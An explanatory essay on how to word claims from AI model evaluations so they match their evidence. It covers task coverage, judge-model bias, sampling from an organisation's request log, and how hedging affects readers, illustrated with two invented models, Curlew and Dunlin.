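Claims about benefit need different guidance, because a benchmark doesn't involve any users. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much a model improves people's ability to do a task. ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI.)

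### A model from psychology

In psychology, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) suggested in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* that every empirical paper should state which people, materials and procedures its findings apply to, and why. This statement should also mention anything about when the study was done that might matter.

In one of their examples, bridge players expected to do better in each session than they did, even though they remembered their past results accurately. The sample statement predicts the same pattern in other games where people regularly face the same opponents, because earlier studies had found similar overconfidence in many settings. It also says that the pattern may hold only for games that combine skill and luck. Readers can then see why the result might extend to other games and where it might fail.

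The same headings work for a model evaluation. The participants are the models and their harness, the materials are the tasks, and the procedures include the prompts, the number of attempts and the scorer. Simons and colleagues also recommend a standard closing sentence saying that the researchers have no reason to think the results depend on anything else. An evaluator who chose four task families for convenience shouldn't write that sentence, because there are good reasons to think other families would give different results.

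### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the claim "Model A is better for enterprise use, scoring 75% on our suite" refers to Curlew, the invented model that averaged 75% on the four task families. Its rival, Dunlin, averaged 70%. The buyer is the insurer that found 45% of its staff's requests belonged to one of those families.

The sentence makes a comparison but gives only one score and doesn't name the rival. "Enterprise use" could mean any work at any organisation. A first revision names the models, the tasks tested and the target tasks:

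> Curlew scored 75% and Dunlin 70% on summarising, explaining, planning and coding. We want to know which is better at handling requests from the insurer's office staff.

The next thing to add is how the evaluator chose the families and how much of the work they cover. Coverage affects even a claim about ranking. If Curlew's average lead of 5 points carried over to the insurer's requests of these kinds, it would add only 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 points to Curlew's overall lead. Dunlin could cancel that by leading on the other 55% of requests by

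2.25 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 4.1 points.

The evaluator has no results for those requests, so the claim has to stop at the 45%.

The ranking of the two models is more certain within the 45%. Curlew led by 3 to 8 points in every family, so it would stay ahead under any mix of the four, provided the insurer's versions of the tasks don't favour Dunlin. The evaluator can also give the interval over families, which puts the average lead between about 1 and 9 points, but should mention that it is calculated as if the families were a random sample.

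The scorer can also affect the result. Suppose a judge model marked the answers, and the insurer's staff marked 100 answers from each model without seeing the judge's verdicts. Staff and judge agreed on 84% of the answers. For each model, the judge passed 12 answers that staff rejected and failed 4 that staff would have used, so it overstated both success rates by 8 points.

If the judge overstates both models' scores equally, the lead doesn't change. But with only 100 staff-marked answers per model, the difference between the two overstatements is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the whole 5-point lead could come from the judge favouring Curlew's style. Staff would have to mark about 470 answers per model to reduce that uncertainty to 5 points.

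The claim also needs the model versions, the date and the harness, since a change of harness moved one model's score on *EnterpriseClawBench* by far more than the gap between the best two models. It should mention whether anyone helped the models or corrected their work. Finally, it should specify which kind of transfer the evaluator expects. "Better for enterprise use" could refer to rank or benefit, and the 75% invites readers to assume level transfer as well. These results support a prediction about rank and nothing more. The finished version might read:

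> In November 2026, Curlew 2.1 scored 75% and Dunlin 4 scored 70% on four kinds of self-contained task: summarising, explaining, planning and coding. We expect Curlew to do better on the insurer's own requests of these kinds, which make up 45% of what its office staff ask for. We have not tested either model on the other 55%. We chose the four kinds because they are easy to score. Curlew led on each, by 3 to 8 points. If they were a random sample of kinds of work, the 95% interval for its average lead would be about 1 to 9 points. Both models used the same harness and worked alone, with one attempt per item. A judge model marked the answers. Its marks matched those of the insurer's staff on 84% of 200 answers, but that sample is too small to show whether it favours either model. We don't know how often staff could use the output for their own requests, or whether either model would save them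 time.

This is much longer than the original, but the first paragraph is short enough for a slide and already contains the most important limit.

### Which evidence supports which claim

The table gives the broadest claim that each kind of evidence can support by itself, along with a tempting one that goes too far.

| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a few convenient task families | Curlew scored higher on these kinds of task | Curlew is better at office work |
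| The same scores and a usage log | These kinds of task make up 45% of requests | Curlew will succeed at 75% of requests |
| A large lead on many varied tests | Curlew will probably lead on similar tests too | Curlew's output will usually be good enough to use |
| Users' verdicts on a random sample of one firm's requests | Curlew's success rate at that firm in that period | Its success rate at other firms or next year |
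| A trial that assigns two models to tasks at random | Which model saves that firm's staff more time | The higher-scoring model always saves more |
| Records from before and after a firm adopted the model | Work became faster after the change | The model made it faster |

### Sampling from an organisation's own log

An organisation that only needs to know about its own work can avoid many of these qualifications by drawing tasks at random from its usage log. Suppose the insurer draws 100 of October's requests and runs Curlew on them, and the staff who made the requests could use the result in 70 cases. The 95% interval is

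70% ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 70% ± 9 points,

or 61% to 79%. That is much narrower than the 25-point margin from Curlew's 2,000 benchmark items, because the requests are a random sample of the insurer's own work.

In NIST's terms, the 70% estimates generalised accuracy, except that the wider set of questions is a real list, not a hypothetical one. The claim can be short: "Staff could use Curlew's output for 70% of a random sample of 100 requests from October 2026 (95% interval 61% to 79%)." It applies only to that insurer and month, because the mix of requests varies between firms and over time.

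The sample has to stay random until the results are counted. *EnterpriseClawBench* kept only about one in six of the requests it recovered, partly because the others were hard to rerun. If the insurer couldn't rerun 20 of its 100 requests and Curlew succeeded on 56 of the other 80, the success rate would still look like 70%. But the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, even before allowing for sampling error. The insurer should report how many requests it dropped and why.

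Comparing two good models takes a larger sample. Suppose Curlew and Dunlin attempt the same 100 requests and get different results on 20 of them. Of those 20, Curlew succeeds on 13 and Dunlin on 7. Curlew leads by 6 points, but the margin of error is about 9 points. The insurer would need around 300 requests to reduce the margin to 5 points.

#### What it costs

Privacy is often the hardest problem. An insurer's log contains customers' medical details and perhaps an employee's questions about her own sick leave. The people who made a request can usually grade the answer themselves, so nobody new has to see it. But the insurer also has to send the request to each model it tests, and one of those may belong to a supplier with no right to see the data. Removing names and figures helps, though it can remove what made the request difficult.

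At 15 minutes a request, grading 100 requests takes 25 hours for each model, and long professional documents take much longer. A judge model can reduce this time only if it agrees closely with staff. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 requests and staff mark 100 to correct its bias. With 84% agreement, the margin of error falls only from 9 points to about 8. With 95% agreement, it would fall to about 5.

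The log also leaves out tasks that nobody yet asks a model to do. The insurer could collect some of these from task diaries and test them separately. It shouldn't simply add them to the 100, because the combined success rate would depend on how many diary tasks it included.

Official guidance on this kind of test is still at an early stage. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations. In a March report on monitoring deployed AI systems, NIST (2026) described best practices and validated methods as nascent.

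### Whether readers notice the limits

There is some evidence that wording changes how people read a claim, though evaluators may doubt this because busy readers will skip the qualifications and remember that Curlew won. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding appeared as a general claim ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

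Human readers and two chatbots rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale. The past tense lowered the average rating by 0.36 points compared with the general claim, and hedging lowered it by 0.30. Hedged claims also seemed less credible, while past-tense claims seemed very slightly more credible. So an evaluator probably loses little credibility by writing "Curlew scored higher on four kinds of task", and may lose more by writing "Curlew might be better".

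The objection is still partly right. The effects were modest, and the past tense made less difference to people without a graduate degree than to psychologists, who knew the field. Most managers who read about benchmarks are probably closer to the first group. The study didn't test qualifications like "45% of requests".

Chatbots may make the problem worse. When asked for the best way to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the general wording 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. A manager who has a chatbot summarise an evaluation could easily get back a broader claim than the evaluator wrote.

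A qualification is easiest to lose when it is in a separate section from the claim. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, examined 533 studies in four leading medical journals. They found that 335 mentioned limits on how far their results applied and 285 contained at least one general claim, so at least 87 did both. Only five of the 285 named the country or region of the sample in the general claim itself. The rewritten claim about Curlew puts the untested 55% in its first paragraph so that someone who cuts the second paragraph still passes on the main limit.

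### What small studies are still good for

Such strict wording makes some small studies useless for a particular purchase, and a buyer is better off knowing that. But a small study can still be enough to rule a model out. If a firm needs a success rate of 80% and a model succeeds on only 4 of 20 randomly drawn requests, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%, so the firm can reject the model after an afternoon's grading.

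Precise wording also lets other people combine small studies. If five evaluators each test the same model on a different set of four families, they cover 20 families between them, which could reduce the margin for the model's average score from 25 points to about 8. Nobody can do that calculation unless all five name their tasks, model version and scorer, rather than just calling the model "good for enterprise use".

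The objection is more convincing as a point about incentives. A supplier that words its claim carefully may lose a sale to one that publishes the bad sentence. Simons and colleagues saw the same problem in psychology, where broad findings are easier to publish, and wanted journals to require the statement from everyone. A large buyer can similarly ask every supplier for the same details, including the share of the buyer's own requests that the tests cover.
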